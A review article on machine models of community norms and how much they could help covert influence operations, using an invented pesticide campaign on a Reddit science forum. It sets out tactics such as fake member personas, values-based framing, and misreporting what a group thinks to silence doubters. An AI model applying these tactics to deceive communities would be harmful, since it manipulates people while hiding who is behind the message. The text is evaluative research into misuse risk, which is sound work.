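# Machine models of community norms and their use in targeted influence operations

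## What norm models and influence operations are

A norm model is a dataset or trained model that predicts what members of a community do, approve of or forbid in a given situation. Social scientists build such models to study how groups differ, and engineers build them to keep AI assistants from giving offence. The same predictions might also help someone run an influence operation, which is an organised attempt by outsiders to change a community's opinions while hiding who they are.

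Suppose a pesticide maker wants readers of r/askscience, a Reddit forum for science questions, to believe that one of its products does not harm bees. It plans to post through accounts that pose as graduate students. Its staff have never used the forum, but they have a model of its norms. *ValueScope* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024) modelled the norms of 13 Reddit communities and found that r/askscience rewards serious and supportive comments. The preference for supportive comments is much weaker on r/shittyaskscience, a parody forum where most comments are sarcastic. The company would therefore know to avoid jokes before it posted anything. It still would not know whether its comments would change readers' minds about the bees, because a Reddit vote shows only that a reader liked a comment.

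### Norms and taboos

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) defines social norms as the informal rules that govern behaviour in groups and societies. Psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which are what people believe the members of a group do, from injunctive norms, which are what people believe the members approve or disapprove of. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) argued that people follow descriptive norms as a shortcut, assuming that what everyone does is probably sensible, and follow injunctive norms because they expect approval or punishment from others. The two kinds of norm often coincide, but they can conflict, as when a street is full of litter in a town where nearly everyone disapproves of littering.

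Both definitions concern beliefs about other people, and such beliefs can be wrong. One study described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry asked landlords whether they would rent to an unmarried couple. All said yes, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. A model trained on their own answers would predict a tolerant group, while one trained on their guesses about each other would predict a divided one. The difference matters to a persuader because people often act on what they think others expect of them rather than on their private views.

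A taboo is an act or topic that a group condemns strongly. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a green hat, which is an insulting gift for a man in China because it implies that his wife is unfaithful, but has good associations in Saudi Arabia. The paper's collection holds more than 2,020 taboos from 77 countries and territories. Some apply only to a smaller group, such as the Tu people in China, who do not eat horse, mule or donkey. Outsiders find taboos hard to learn because people seldom state them as prohibitions. A guidebook, for example, might mention only that a man should wait for a woman to offer her hand.

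### How a norm model works

Some norm models are databases. *NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) contains 155,000 norms. Paid annotators received a setting and a behaviour, then described the circumstances in which people would find that behaviour expected, acceptable or unexpected. For example, drinking coffee is normal for a customer in a café but breaks the norm for the barista on shift or a child in a classroom. The annotators all lived in the United States, which limits the database's usefulness for other places. One annotator, probably familiar with Cambodia, marked honouring one's ancestors at Cambodian New Year as normal, while another marked it as unexpected. Anyone who wants the data must first agree not to use it maliciously.

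ValueScope is a model trained on votes instead of annotators' labels. Park and colleagues first trained a predictor for each forum to estimate a comment's score (upvotes minus downvotes) from its text, the title of the post above it and the time. They then had a language model rewrite real comments to vary one quality by degrees, for instance from "very toxic" to "very supportive", while keeping the content the same. The difference between the predicted scores of the original and the rewrite is an estimate of how much the change of tone affects the score. In their illustration, turning "ty!" into "thank you" raises formality from 0.2 to 0.4 and the predicted score from 2 to 5. Many such comparisons trace a curve, and its peak marks the tone that the forum's members like best.

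This method estimates what members approve of, which is the injunctive side of norms, but not what they believe is common. Park and colleagues suggest that it could help moderators and steer text generators towards replies that suit each community. The pesticide company would be interested in the second use.

### Influence operations and two kinds of tailoring

Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, define influence operations as covert or deceptive efforts to influence a target audience's opinions. The definition applies whether or not the message is true and regardless of who sends it. The pesticide campaign would therefore count even if the product were safe for bees, because the graduate students are fake. Some operators want to persuade people, while others want to stir up those who already agree with them or just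 fill a discussion with noise so that an unwelcome story gets less attention. When the goal is noise, the quality of any single message matters far less, and knowledge of norms presumably matters less too.

An operator who wants to persuade can fit a message to its audience in two ways. Microtargeting means choosing or writing a message for a person according to that person's traits, such as age, party or personality. Community tailoring means writing a message to fit the norms, language and taboos of a group. A microtargeted advertisement on pesticides might stress food prices to an anxious parent and property rights to a conservative farmer. A community-tailored post on r/askscience would be the same for every reader, and would be sober, helpful and free of personal anecdotes.

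Most experiments on tailored persuasion test microtargeting, which requires data about individuals. Norm models are relevant to community tailoring, which can work from a group's public writing, and results for microtargeting may not apply to it. A post that misjudges a community can expose its author, whereas an advertisement that misjudges one person's character is probably just less effective. Goldstein and colleagues note that some operations came to light because a fake persona used slang that a real member would not have used. Norm knowledge might therefore help an operator stay hidden longer without making the argument more convincing. An experiment that shows people a single message and asks their opinion would miss that benefit.

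### What a norm model has to beat

Uplift is how much more an operator can achieve with a tool than without it. Its size depends on what "without it" means, which has three sensible interpretations for a norm model.

One is a generic message, the best message available without any information about the recipient or the group. A fair test needs a generic message that someone has worked on as hard as the tailored version, because almost any tailored text will look good beside a clumsy generic message.

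Another is an ordinary chatbot that knows only the name of the community. The pesticide company could ask one to write a comment for r/askscience. General models already predict everyday norms in the United States more accurately than most people do, though Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, found them much weaker at predicting how norms differ across 90 societies. The chatbots that He and colleagues tested also often broke taboos in conversation that they could identify when asked directly. A specialised norm model is therefore most useful where a general model can't predict the community's norms or doesn't follow them. It may add little for a large English-language forum.

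The last is a hired local, here a long-standing member of the forum whom the company pays to write. Locals know the norms without a model and notice when they change, but they cost money and can turn on their employer. Russian operators once hired freelance journalists who did not know whom they were working for, and the scheme failed when the journalists looked into the outlets publishing them. A norm model that only matches a local's skill could still be worth having because it is cheap and would not expose the operation. The uplift would then be in cost and secrecy, so comparing how persuasive the messages are would not reveal it.

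### How researchers measure persuasion

The basic method is to randomly assign people to groups, show the groups different things and compare the results. The control group sees no message or one on an unrelated subject. Researchers usually report the difference between groups in percentage points (pp) or standard deviations (SD). Percentage points measure a change in a share of people or on a 0 to 100 scale. Standard deviations express an effect relative to how widely people's answers vary.

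In an invented example, three groups of 1,000 people each rate the safety of the pesticide from 0 to 100. The control group averages 50, the group that read a generic message averages 54, and the group that read a community-tailored message averages 55. Individual answers have a standard deviation of 25.

| Comparison | Difference | In SD |
|---|---|---|
| Generic message against control | 4 pp | 0.16 |
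| Tailored message against control | 5 pp | 0.20 |
| Tailored message against generic message | 1 pp | 0.04 |

The tailored message works, but the generic one would have produced nearly all of the same effect. The uplift from tailoring is 1 point, which is far harder to detect than the full effect. To have an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment with these numbers needs about 400 people in each group if the difference is 5 points, and about 9,800 if it is 1 point. A study can therefore be large enough to show that a message persuades but much too small to show whether the tailoring helped. If such a study finds no difference between tailored and generic text, that is weak evidence that none exists.

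Outside the laboratory, many people never see the message. The intent-to-treat effect is the average effect on everyone assigned to a treatment, whether or not they received it. If one in five people assigned to the tailored message open it, its 5-point effect falls to 1 point across the group, and the uplift falls to 0.2 points.

An experiment by Cialdini and colleagues shows why the choice of control and the exclusion of participants matter. The researchers either littered the floor of a hospital car park or swept it clean, left a handbill on every windscreen, and watched what 139 returning drivers did with theirs. On the littered floor 41% dropped the handbill, compared with 11% on the clean floor, a difference of 30 percentage points. This figure compares two opposite conditions, and without an ordinary car park as a control, it can't show how far either one moved drivers from their usual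 behaviour. Half of the drivers also saw an assistant drop a handbill in front of them, which was meant to draw their attention to the floor. The researchers counted only the 93% of this group who seemed to notice, whereas an intent-to-treat analysis would have counted them all.

Researchers who try enough analyses will find something striking by luck. Preregistration guards against this by having them file their predictions and method before they collect the data. Eriksson and colleagues, for example, explored one language model's answers, registered two of the patterns they saw, and then confirmed both in three other models.

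Investigators of real influence operations usually have no comparison group, so they measure clicks and shares instead, which Goldstein and colleagues consider poor proxies for influence.

### The forecast of 2023

Goldstein and colleagues, from OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, published their report in January 2023, after an October 2021 workshop with 30 specialists in AI, influence operations and policy. They focused mainly on GPT-3, from 2020. They expected cheaper text to draw in more propagandists and to favour firms that sell propaganda as a service. They also expected campaigns to grow, and thought chatbots might argue with targets one at a time. Messages would become more credible, and harder to catch because operators would no longer need to paste the same words into hundreds of accounts. They concluded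 in a summary, *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns*, that language models would be useful to propagandists and would probably transform online influence operations.

Part of the case was a cost calculation. Suppose a person can write *W* posts an hour or review *R* machine-written posts an hour, and a share *p* of the machine's posts is good enough to use. If running the model costs next to nothing, the machine is cheaper whenever *R*/*W* is greater than 1/*p*. If one post in five is usable, the machine is cheaper when a person can read more than five posts in the time it takes to write one. This is a sound argument about the cost of producing text, but it doesn't address the text's effect on readers.

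Goldstein and colleagues were more tentative in their forecast about culture. They thought that a language model could act as an "autocorrect for cultural context" for operators unfamiliar with their targets. They also imagined a separate version of an article for every demographic group, but would not predict that this would be worthwhile. They wrote that it depended on how much more persuasive highly tailored text is than one or a few articles by human writers.

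They also left open whether operators would gain from using models built for influence instead of general ones. Fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on a chosen set of examples, was already cheap enough for many groups to attempt. One researcher had fine-tuned a model on posts from the forum 4chan and used it to publish more than 30,000 posts there in about three days. An operator with data on what people click might train a model to persuade. But if most operations depend on posting large numbers of short messages to distracted readers, a better model may help little.

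A later forecast, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), went further and described groups of AI agents that would work with little supervision and fit their messages to each community's beliefs and cultural cues. Operators now use language models in real campaigns, but as of October 2026, nobody had shown that fully autonomous swarms were in wide use, according to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026).

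None of these forecasts is based on a measured comparison between community-tailored messages and good generic ones. The evidence has to show whether a message that fits a community's norms changes more opinions or behaviour than the best message written without knowledge of those norms. If it does, the evidence also has to show how much of that gain an operator could already get from a general chatbot or a paid local.

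## How well machines predict a community's norms

Researchers have built norm models by paying people to write norms down, by training on a community's votes, and by prompting or adjusting a general language model to answer as members of a culture would. Prompting is the cheapest method, so an operator needs the others only where prompting predicts norms poorly. Few researchers have tested prompting on small communities.

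### Writing norms down by hand

A NormBank entry can condition a behaviour on the setting, the environment (such as the time of day or the country), the person's role, attributes such as age or religion, and what else the person is doing. Ziems and colleagues started from 129 settings and had GPT-3 propose roles and behaviours for each as a starting point for the annotators.

For example, spitting at a dentist's office is unexpected from the dentist or a patient checking in, but a patient in the chair is supposed to rinse and spit. The label therefore depends on the person's role and activity, which a simple rule against spitting indoors would miss. Conditions can also interact. A waiter may drink soda, and people may generally drink soda while they work, but a waiter may not drink it while working.

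When Ziems and colleagues had other people check a sample of NormBank entries, the checkers judged only 55% fully correct, partly because they came from different backgrounds and disagreed about what is normal. Given a behaviour and a label, a version of GPT-3 that had seen only a few examples wrote conditions that the checkers judged correct 61% of the time, compared with 46% for the best model trained on NormBank, although GPT-3 tended to choose more obvious conditions.

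About 40,000 of NormBank's norms, or 24%, mention a person's country, religion, ethnicity, social class, education, age, gender or sexuality. The rest don't specify a person's group, and most chatbots could probably supply them. NormBank's settings are physical places such as banks, buses and hospitals, so it also would not help the pesticide company on r/askscience.

Other datasets cover more of the world but usually treat a country as a single culture. He and colleagues describe several, including BLEnD, which has 52,600 questions and answers about daily life in 16 countries and territories, and NormAd, which has 2,600 stories about social values in 75 countries. Their own taboo collection is an exception because it also covers smaller groups.

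### Learning norms from votes

ValueScope's curves follow the return potential model, which the psychologist Jay Jackson proposed in the 1960s. Each curve plots a group's approval against the amount of some quality, such as formality. If the curve lies mostly above zero, the group guides its members more by praise than by punishment. That was true of all 13 Reddit communities in the study, although the politics forums gave less praise than the gender forums.

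Park and colleagues draw the curve with two predictors. One scores a comment's politeness, supportiveness, sarcasm, humour and formality. To score formality, for example, it compares the comment with others, picks the more formal of each pair, and calculates how often the comment is picked. It was trained on pairs that GPT-4 had labelled. The researchers also measured each comment's length in characters.

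The other predictor estimates a comment's votes. Given two real comments from a forum, it picked the one with more net votes 73.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For a comment *a* and its rewrite *a′*, the curve plots the change in predicted votes, *ψ*(*a′*) − *ψ*(*a*), against the change in tone score, *φ*(*a′*) − *φ*(*a*).

The result shows how to speak in a forum, but gives little information about which claims or topics its members won't tolerate. Park and colleagues also left deleted comments out of the training data. That makes sense for measuring votes, but moderators probably delete many of the worst breaches, so the data contains few examples of broken taboos.

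A comment can match a forum's tone and still not pass as a member's. Three people familiar with each topic judged 71% of the machine rewrites suitable for posting, compared with 91% of the originals, although some of the rewrites were deliberately toxic. They took half of the rewrites for human writing, compared with 81% of the originals. They said that "politically correct" language was often a sign of machine writing.

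Forums also change. In 2021 some members of r/wallstreetbets, a forum about risky share trading, thought it was too toxic and started r/wallstreetbetsnew. The original forum then became less supportive and more humorous. Park and colleagues tried to predict such shifts from how strongly a forum's members felt about a quality and how much they agreed, but these two measures explained only 9% to 28% of later change, depending on the quality. An operator would therefore have to keep retraining the model on new votes.

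Much of ValueScope comes from general models. GPT-4 sorted the forums into topics and supplied the judgements of tone, and a smaller language model wrote the variations. The votes are the only ingredient a chatbot doesn't have, and other researchers later used a similar signal when they fine-tuned a model on successful Reddit comments. Park and colleagues compared versions of their vote predictor with more or less context, but they did not report how often an ordinary chatbot would pick the higher-scoring comment. The specialised predictor would add about four percentage points over a chatbot that managed 70%, and nearly 19 over one that managed 55%.

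### How well chatbots predict American norms

The best evidence on general models comes from *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025), a study of everyday behaviour in the United States. The researchers combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. They also recruited 555 participants online in January 2023, balanced by gender, age, politics and education. Each person rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), which gave about 40 ratings per scenario. The researchers asked each model five times to estimate the average American rating and took the mean of its answers.

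The researchers scored models and people by how far their ratings were from the group's average. If the average rating for singing on a bus is 3, a person who rated it 5 is off by 2 points, and a model that estimated 3.5 is off by half a point. The researchers averaged these errors over all the scenarios, and a model outperformed a person if its average error was smaller. Because people could give only whole numbers, they repeated the comparison with the models' estimates rounded.

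| Model | Average error (points) | People outperformed | People outperformed after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

These percentages overstate the models' advantage, because the models estimated an average while the people gave their own opinion. Someone who loves singing on buses may know that other passengers hate it. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of what is appropriate is itself a judgement about a shared standard. That is partly true, but it would be fairer to have people estimate the average too. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026) reports such a test by the same group, with 320 people and six models. The models were still more accurate than most people, and combining their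 estimates with human ones improved accuracy further.

The models also tended to err in the same direction on the same scenarios, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.60. All four rated kissing at the cinema as much more acceptable than people did (6.1 to 7.5, against a human average of 4.6) and mumbling there as much less acceptable (1.0 to 1.9, against 4.0). Strimling and colleagues suggest that films and books overrepresent kissing in cinemas, and that the models failed to recognise mumbling as the considerate way to talk during a film. Three of the four also rated reading in church as less acceptable than people did, perhaps because they associated it with novels while people thought of hymns and scripture. An operator who checked one chatbot's answer against another's would therefore often miss an error that both had made.

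These results concern the average of a broad national sample, which can hide differences between groups. If half the country rated a behaviour 8 and the other half 2, a model that answered 5 would get a perfect score and be wrong about everyone. Members of a small community may also have joined it because they differ from the average. The test also doesn't measure what people believe others approve of, so a model could do well on it and still miss a case like that of the landlords who misjudged each other.

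### How well they predict differences between societies

A model's ability to tell one society from another is a better guide to how it handles unfamiliar groups. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday scenarios. Eriksson and colleagues later asked four models to estimate each society's average rating.

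| Model | Correlation across scenarios within a society | Correlation across societies for one scenario | Estimated differences between societies, as a share of real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.33 | 47% |

The results in the first column look excellent and those in the second look poor, but they are compatible. People nearly everywhere agree that some behaviours are fine and others rude, so a model that gave the same answers for every country would still do well within each. It would fail only at predicting which countries are stricter about a given behaviour. Outsiders need help with that prediction, since they can already guess the norms that everyone shares.

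GPT-5 outperformed 99% of the individual Americans in the earlier study, but an average of only 55% of each society's respondents across the 90 societies in this one, and 5% in the society where it did worst. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average, at 82%. The two studies used different scenarios and scales, so their results are only roughly comparable.

The models predicted norms best for kissing and flirting and worst for talking and reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in vulgar behaviour. Few people would write about where it is rude to read a newspaper. If that explanation is right, a model learns a group's norms only if someone has thought them worth discussing.

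Prompting in the local language helped slightly, but no model detected the differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic. Naming a subgroup also helped very little. When the researchers asked GPT-5 about university students instead of people in general, its estimates changed considerably, although the students in the survey had given almost the same answers as everyone else. Its accuracy across societies rose only from 0.28 to 0.30. The model seems to have assumed differences that didn't exist, so naming a small group in a prompt may not be enough to target it accurately.

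The models were also bad at judging how norms had changed. For 26 of the societies, the researchers had a survey from about 20 years earlier. Three of the four models correctly guessed whether a behaviour had become more or less acceptable only 46% to 52% of the time. Always answering "more acceptable" would have been right 56% of the time. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro beat that baseline, at 65%.

Some of the models' apparent error may come from the survey, because its samples were not representative and about 70% of respondents were students. Stronger models released since may do better, although GPT-5.4 was no better than GPT-5 at telling societies apart.

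A model built on survey data may fill some of the gap. *Same flavours, different taste buds* (2026) predicts norms from how much moral concern a behaviour arouses, what kind of concern it is, and how sensitive each society is to that kind. Its method accounts for 88% of the variation in the same 150 norms across the 90 societies. That figure may include differences between behaviours, which chatbots already predict well, so it is hard to compare with the low correlations above. Still, it suggests that a modest survey of what a society cares about could predict many norms that nobody has asked about.

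### Prompting and steering a model towards a culture

An operator might also tell a chatbot to answer as a member of the target culture, which researchers call cultural prompting. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, tested this with eight models and six countries. They used Geert Hofstede's questionnaire, which scores countries on six dimensions such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy, and added up the differences between each model's scores and the country's real ones. When the prompt named no country, five of the eight models were closest to the United States.

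Naming the country brought seven of the eight models closer to the real answers overall, but moved Llama 3.1 further away. The gain was largest for India, where the total distance fell by 22%. The distance fell by 19% for Japan and 17% for China, but the models' answers for both countries remained far off. No model came close to the Chinese answers, including the two made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. For France, the distance grew, and all eight models gave answers closer to American ones than to French ones when told to answer as French people.

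Naming a country in the prompt can improve a model's predictions more than writing the prompt in that country's language. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), the same researchers tested six models on the United States and China. Switching the prompt from English to Chinese brought the answers 15% closer to those of Chinese respondents, while naming China in an English prompt brought them 30% closer. Naming China in a Chinese prompt was less accurate than naming it in an English one.

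These questionnaires test whether a model can imitate a population's values, which is not quite the same as predicting its norms. Advice is an even less direct test. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) presented three models with ten dilemmas about matters such as marriage and family duty, on behalf of users from ten countries. On a scale from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than local survey answers. The gap was largest for Nigeria (1.85 points) and India (0.82). Japan was the exception, as the models treated Japanese users as more group-minded than Japanese survey answers suggest.

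The exact sizes are uncertain because the study compared advice on arranged marriage with survey answers about divorce, and used other AI models to score the advice. A model might also predict correctly what most Nigerians think and still advise something else. But an operator who asks for a post aimed at Nigerians and doesn't check the result could easily get one that sounds foreign.

Operators who can run an open model on their own computers can alter its internal workings. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Activation steering adds a fixed list to these numbers to push the model's answers in a chosen direction. If *h* is the original list, the steered version is *h* + *αv*, where *v* is the direction and *α* sets the strength. Researchers find *v* by giving the model many pairs of texts that differ only in the value they express and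 averaging the differences between the resulting lists.

Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, used this method on three small open models, with Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam as targets. They used two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with security to concern with self-expression. They posed dilemmas rather than asking the models about their values. One dilemma was whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. They then measured how strongly each model favoured either answer.

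Steering worked, but pushing a model along one scale also moved it along the other. Dang and colleagues divided the unwanted movement by the intended movement and got ratios between 0.72 and 0.81. At a ratio of 0.8, pushing a model 10 points on one scale also moves it 8 points on the other. An operator who wanted a model to sound more religious might also make it sound less trusting and less tolerant of homosexuality. Adding a detailed description of the country to the prompt reduced the ratios to between 0.53 and 0.74.

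The two scales are correlated among real countries as well, so the side effect will sometimes be accurate. But it is a problem for communities that don't fit the usual pattern, such as a devout congregation that welcomes gay members. The targets were also national averages, which Dang and colleagues acknowledge can overlook subcultures. One model's score on a general knowledge test also fell from 61% to 53% under the strongest combination of steering and prompting.

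### Taboos

A study by He and colleagues tested 12 models on taboos with direct yes-or-no questions, such as whether one can give a green hat to a Chinese man. In English, the models answered between 45% and 77% of the questions correctly, while random guessing would get about half right. The researchers also hid taboos in ordinary requests and had GPT-4o judge whether the replies were offensive. The models broke the taboo in 67% to 92% of these cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 71% of the direct questions correctly but broke the taboo in 87% of the ordinary requests.

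A careful operator could get round part of this problem by asking the chatbot directly whether a draft post breaks any of the target group's taboos. The chatbot would still miss taboos it doesn't know. It would also raise some false alarms, since the models wrongly objected to between 11% and 42% of harmless acts. Most of the 12 models were small or are now old, so current ones may do better.

When He and colleagues fine-tuned models on taboos, the models learned more of them and applied them more often in conversation. The models also identified taboos too readily until the researchers added material on people's values from the World Values Survey. A specialised model can therefore help, but only with taboos that someone has recorded. The researchers collected theirs from government publications, academic reports and travel blogs, and discarded any that appeared only once in a less reliable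 source. Any taboo that a community never explains to outsiders would be missing from both the training and the test.

### What is left for a specialised model

General chatbots predict everyday American norms so well that a specialised model could improve on them very little. In Strimling and colleagues' study, GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variation between scenarios. Some of the remaining variation is noise, because each human average came from only about 40 ratings. Even a perfect model would have missed these averages by about a quarter of a point, according to a rough calculation from the study's margins of error.

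Models could improve much more at predicting differences between countries, and data on those differences exist. But an operator could look up the published survey results instead. Knowing whether people in another country object to singing on a bus is also of little use to a propagandist, who would rather know how they argue, whom they trust and which subjects they avoid.

A specialised model should help most with small communities, because little has been written about them, but the same shortage makes them hard to model. Park and colleagues chose the most active forums on their topics so as to have enough data, and rewrote 50,000 comments from each in addition to those they used for training. A forum with a few hundred regular members might not produce that many in years. They also worked only in English. A group that uses a minority language is likely to have less public text, and Eriksson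 and colleagues found that chatbots' estimates fitted African societies less well than Western ones. A specialised model is therefore probably both more needed and harder to build for such groups.

Fast-changing slang is easier to collect, since anyone can read a public forum, but an operator may not need a trained model for it. Pasting a few hundred recent posts into a chatbot's prompt would give it the current slang and perhaps much of the tone. None of these studies compared a specialised model with a chatbot given recent posts from the same small community. The specialised model's advantage over such a chatbot is therefore unknown, and may be smaller than its advantage over chatbots given only a group's name.

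Unwritten taboos are the hardest norms to predict, because members who respect them leave no trace and moderators may delete the posts that break them. Private chat groups may have neither votes nor any text that an outsider can read. A paid insider in such a group could tell an operator things that no model has had the data to learn.

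## What social psychology says norm knowledge can do for a persuader

If the pesticide company has learned the norms of r/askscience, from a model or a paid member, it could use them to pass its accounts off as members, argue from values the forum already holds, mislead members about what the others think, or exploit taboos to anger members or turn them against a critic. Psychologists have tested parts of all four uses, but mostly with honest messages such as climate appeals and radio dramas, so their results don't carry over directly to a covert campaign.

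### Passing as a member

Readers usually trust a fellow member more than a stranger with something to sell. They also take a member's post as a sign of what the group thinks. An operator who poses as a member gets both benefits until readers see through the disguise.

The closest experiment, reported in *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025), used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to any comment that changes it. Three language models wrote replies to 13,504 posts on social and political topics, all from before 2016. Software then scored the texts for nine social signals, such as sharing knowledge, expressing trust in the other person or stressing similarity.

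Human comments that had earned a delta shared knowledge and stressed similarity more often than other comments did. They rarely expressed trust, which ranked second to last among the nine signals. Nearly all the machine replies expressed trust, often with the stock phrase that gives the paper its title, so the models didn't sound like the forum's successful members. Even so, crowd workers who compared machine replies with comments that had earned a delta judged the machine reply more likely to change the poster's mind in 83% of cases.

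Sounding like a member and seeming persuasive are apparently separate skills. The models were given only the post and a request to change the poster's view, so an operator could get the same replies from an ordinary chatbot without a norm model. But the crowd workers were not forum regulars, and the original posters never read the replies, so the study did not measure whether beliefs changed or whether members would have spotted the impostor. It also used GPT-3.5 and two small open models, all now old.

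### Framing a position in the group's own values

*Morally reframed arguments can affect support for political candidates* describes moral reframing as arguing for your position in terms of the other side's moral values. American conservatives endorse loyalty, authority and purity more strongly than liberals do. An environmental appeal about spoiled land may therefore move conservatives more than one about harm, because it gives them a reason they already accept.

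Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested this idea in 2013 with articles in the style of newspaper opinion pieces. One described environmental damage as harm, and another as contamination of something pure. Conservatives who read the purity article expressed more favourable attitudes to environmental protection just after reading it.

A much larger test included a purity message that Feinberg and Willer helped write. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 31,324 Americans to one of 17 climate messages or to no message. The purity message called the country's natural monuments sacred and asked people to write about whether they should stay pure. It increased donations to environmental groups and promises to move money out of banks that fund fossil fuels, combined in a single measure, by 6 percentage points (0.21 SD). Among Republicans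 the gain was 7 points, with a margin of error from 2 to 11, while most of the other messages had little effect on them. The donations were real, so purity messages can change behaviour.

Those gains are relative to no message at all. A message about what people can achieve together, and how good it feels, did about as well on the same measure across the whole sample without depending on conservative values. Goldwert and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two. The experiment therefore shows that a values-based message can work, and suggests that it may have an advantage among Republicans, but it doesn't show that such a message works better than a good generic one. Only 25% of participants responded to a follow-up two weeks later, too few to show whether any effect had lasted.

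Other tests have found little support for moral reframing. Wolsko and colleagues (2016), in *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, studied how moral framing affected attitudes to climate change and conservation. Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026), in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*, repeated the work with a preregistered design. In both of their studies, appeals to conservative values failed to close the gap between liberals and conservatives in environmental attitudes and intentions. *Green and Good?*, also preregistered, tested five moral frames on 715 American adults. Matching the frame to a person's values did not increase their support for climate policy or make the message seem more effective to them, but a mismatch made it seem less effective.

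One explanation is that the groups differ less than the theory assumes. In *Red, blue, and morally alike*, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) asked people for their most important moral value instead of guessing it from their politics. Across three experiments with 3,455 participants, most liberals and most conservatives gave the same answer, care and compassion. Climate messages that matched a person's top value modestly raised concern and policy support, but messages based on the wrong value backfired among moderates and conservatives.

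If most people put care first, a generic appeal to care already fits most of the audience. A norm model would then be useful mainly for identifying communities with unusual values and tailoring appeals to them.

### Misreporting what the group thinks

People often act on what they believe others think, so a false report of a group's views might change what its members do. Tankard and Paluck (2016), in *Norm Perception as a Vehicle for Social Change*, argued that people draw these beliefs from only a few sources and seldom get them right. The Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms* lists three: the behaviour and opinions of individuals, summaries such as polls, and signals from institutions such as courts. An operator can imitate individuals with fake accounts or invent a poll, but faking a court ruling is much harder.

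The best-known experiments on perceived norms used all three sources. Tankard and Paluck began the research for *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (2017) before the US Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in June 2015. They recruited more than 1,600 people, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*, and gave them a made-up expert opinion that a favourable ruling was either very likely or very unlikely. In a separate study, they surveyed 1,063 people five times before and after the ruling.

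Fictional characters can also be the source. *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (Paluck, 2009) reports a year-long field experiment in Rwanda a decade after the genocide. The experiment randomly assigned communities to listen to one of two radio soap operas. One was *New Dawn*, about two villages in conflict, in which a young couple from opposite sides defy their leaders and start a peace movement. The other was about health.

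In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) studied married men in Saudi Arabia, where women needed a male guardian's approval to work. The sample was 500 men, according to J-PAL's *The Effects of Misperceptions of Social Norms on Female Labor Force Participation*. The vast majority privately supported women working outside the home but thought that far fewer men like them did. The researchers told a random selection of the men what share actually supported it, then offered to sign their wives up for a job-matching service.

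| Experiment | Perceived norms | Private opinions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tankard and Paluck, made-up forecast | More supportive | More supportive | None reported |
| Tankard and Paluck, real ruling | More supportive | No change | None reported |
| Paluck, Rwandan radio | Changed | Little change | More open dissent and cooperation |
| Bursztyn and colleagues, Saudi men | Corrected | Already supportive | More sign-ups; more wives applied and interviewed for jobs |

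Perceived norms shifted in every case, but private opinions clearly shifted only in the controlled test that used the made-up forecast. Tankard told the Association for Psychological Science that opinions are harder to shift because people connect them to other views, such as their religious beliefs. The survey around the ruling had no comparison group because everyone in the country heard the news, but a second set of data showed the same pattern.

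An operator may not need to change opinions. The pesticide company would gain a good deal if members who doubted its claims thought they were alone and stopped replying. The Saudi study is the most worrying here, because the men already had a false belief about the norm, and it seems to have held them back. Bursztyn and colleagues found that four months after the belief was corrected, the men's wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for jobs. The study suggests that such a belief can restrain people who privately disagree with the supposed norm, but it doesn't show how easily an operator could create one, because nobody had planted the men's belief.

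These experiments provide less evidence about whether cultural knowledge makes the message work. The Rwandan writers of *New Dawn* tailored it thoroughly to the community, using popular proverbs, traditional songs and the routines of village life. But the health drama was presumably also written for Rwandans, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the plot and its lessons. It does not show how a clumsy foreign version would have done.

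Misreporting a norm also requires the operator to know both what members privately think and what they believe the others think. Few norm models contain both, and forum votes and most norm surveys record at most one.

### Using taboos to anger people or discredit someone

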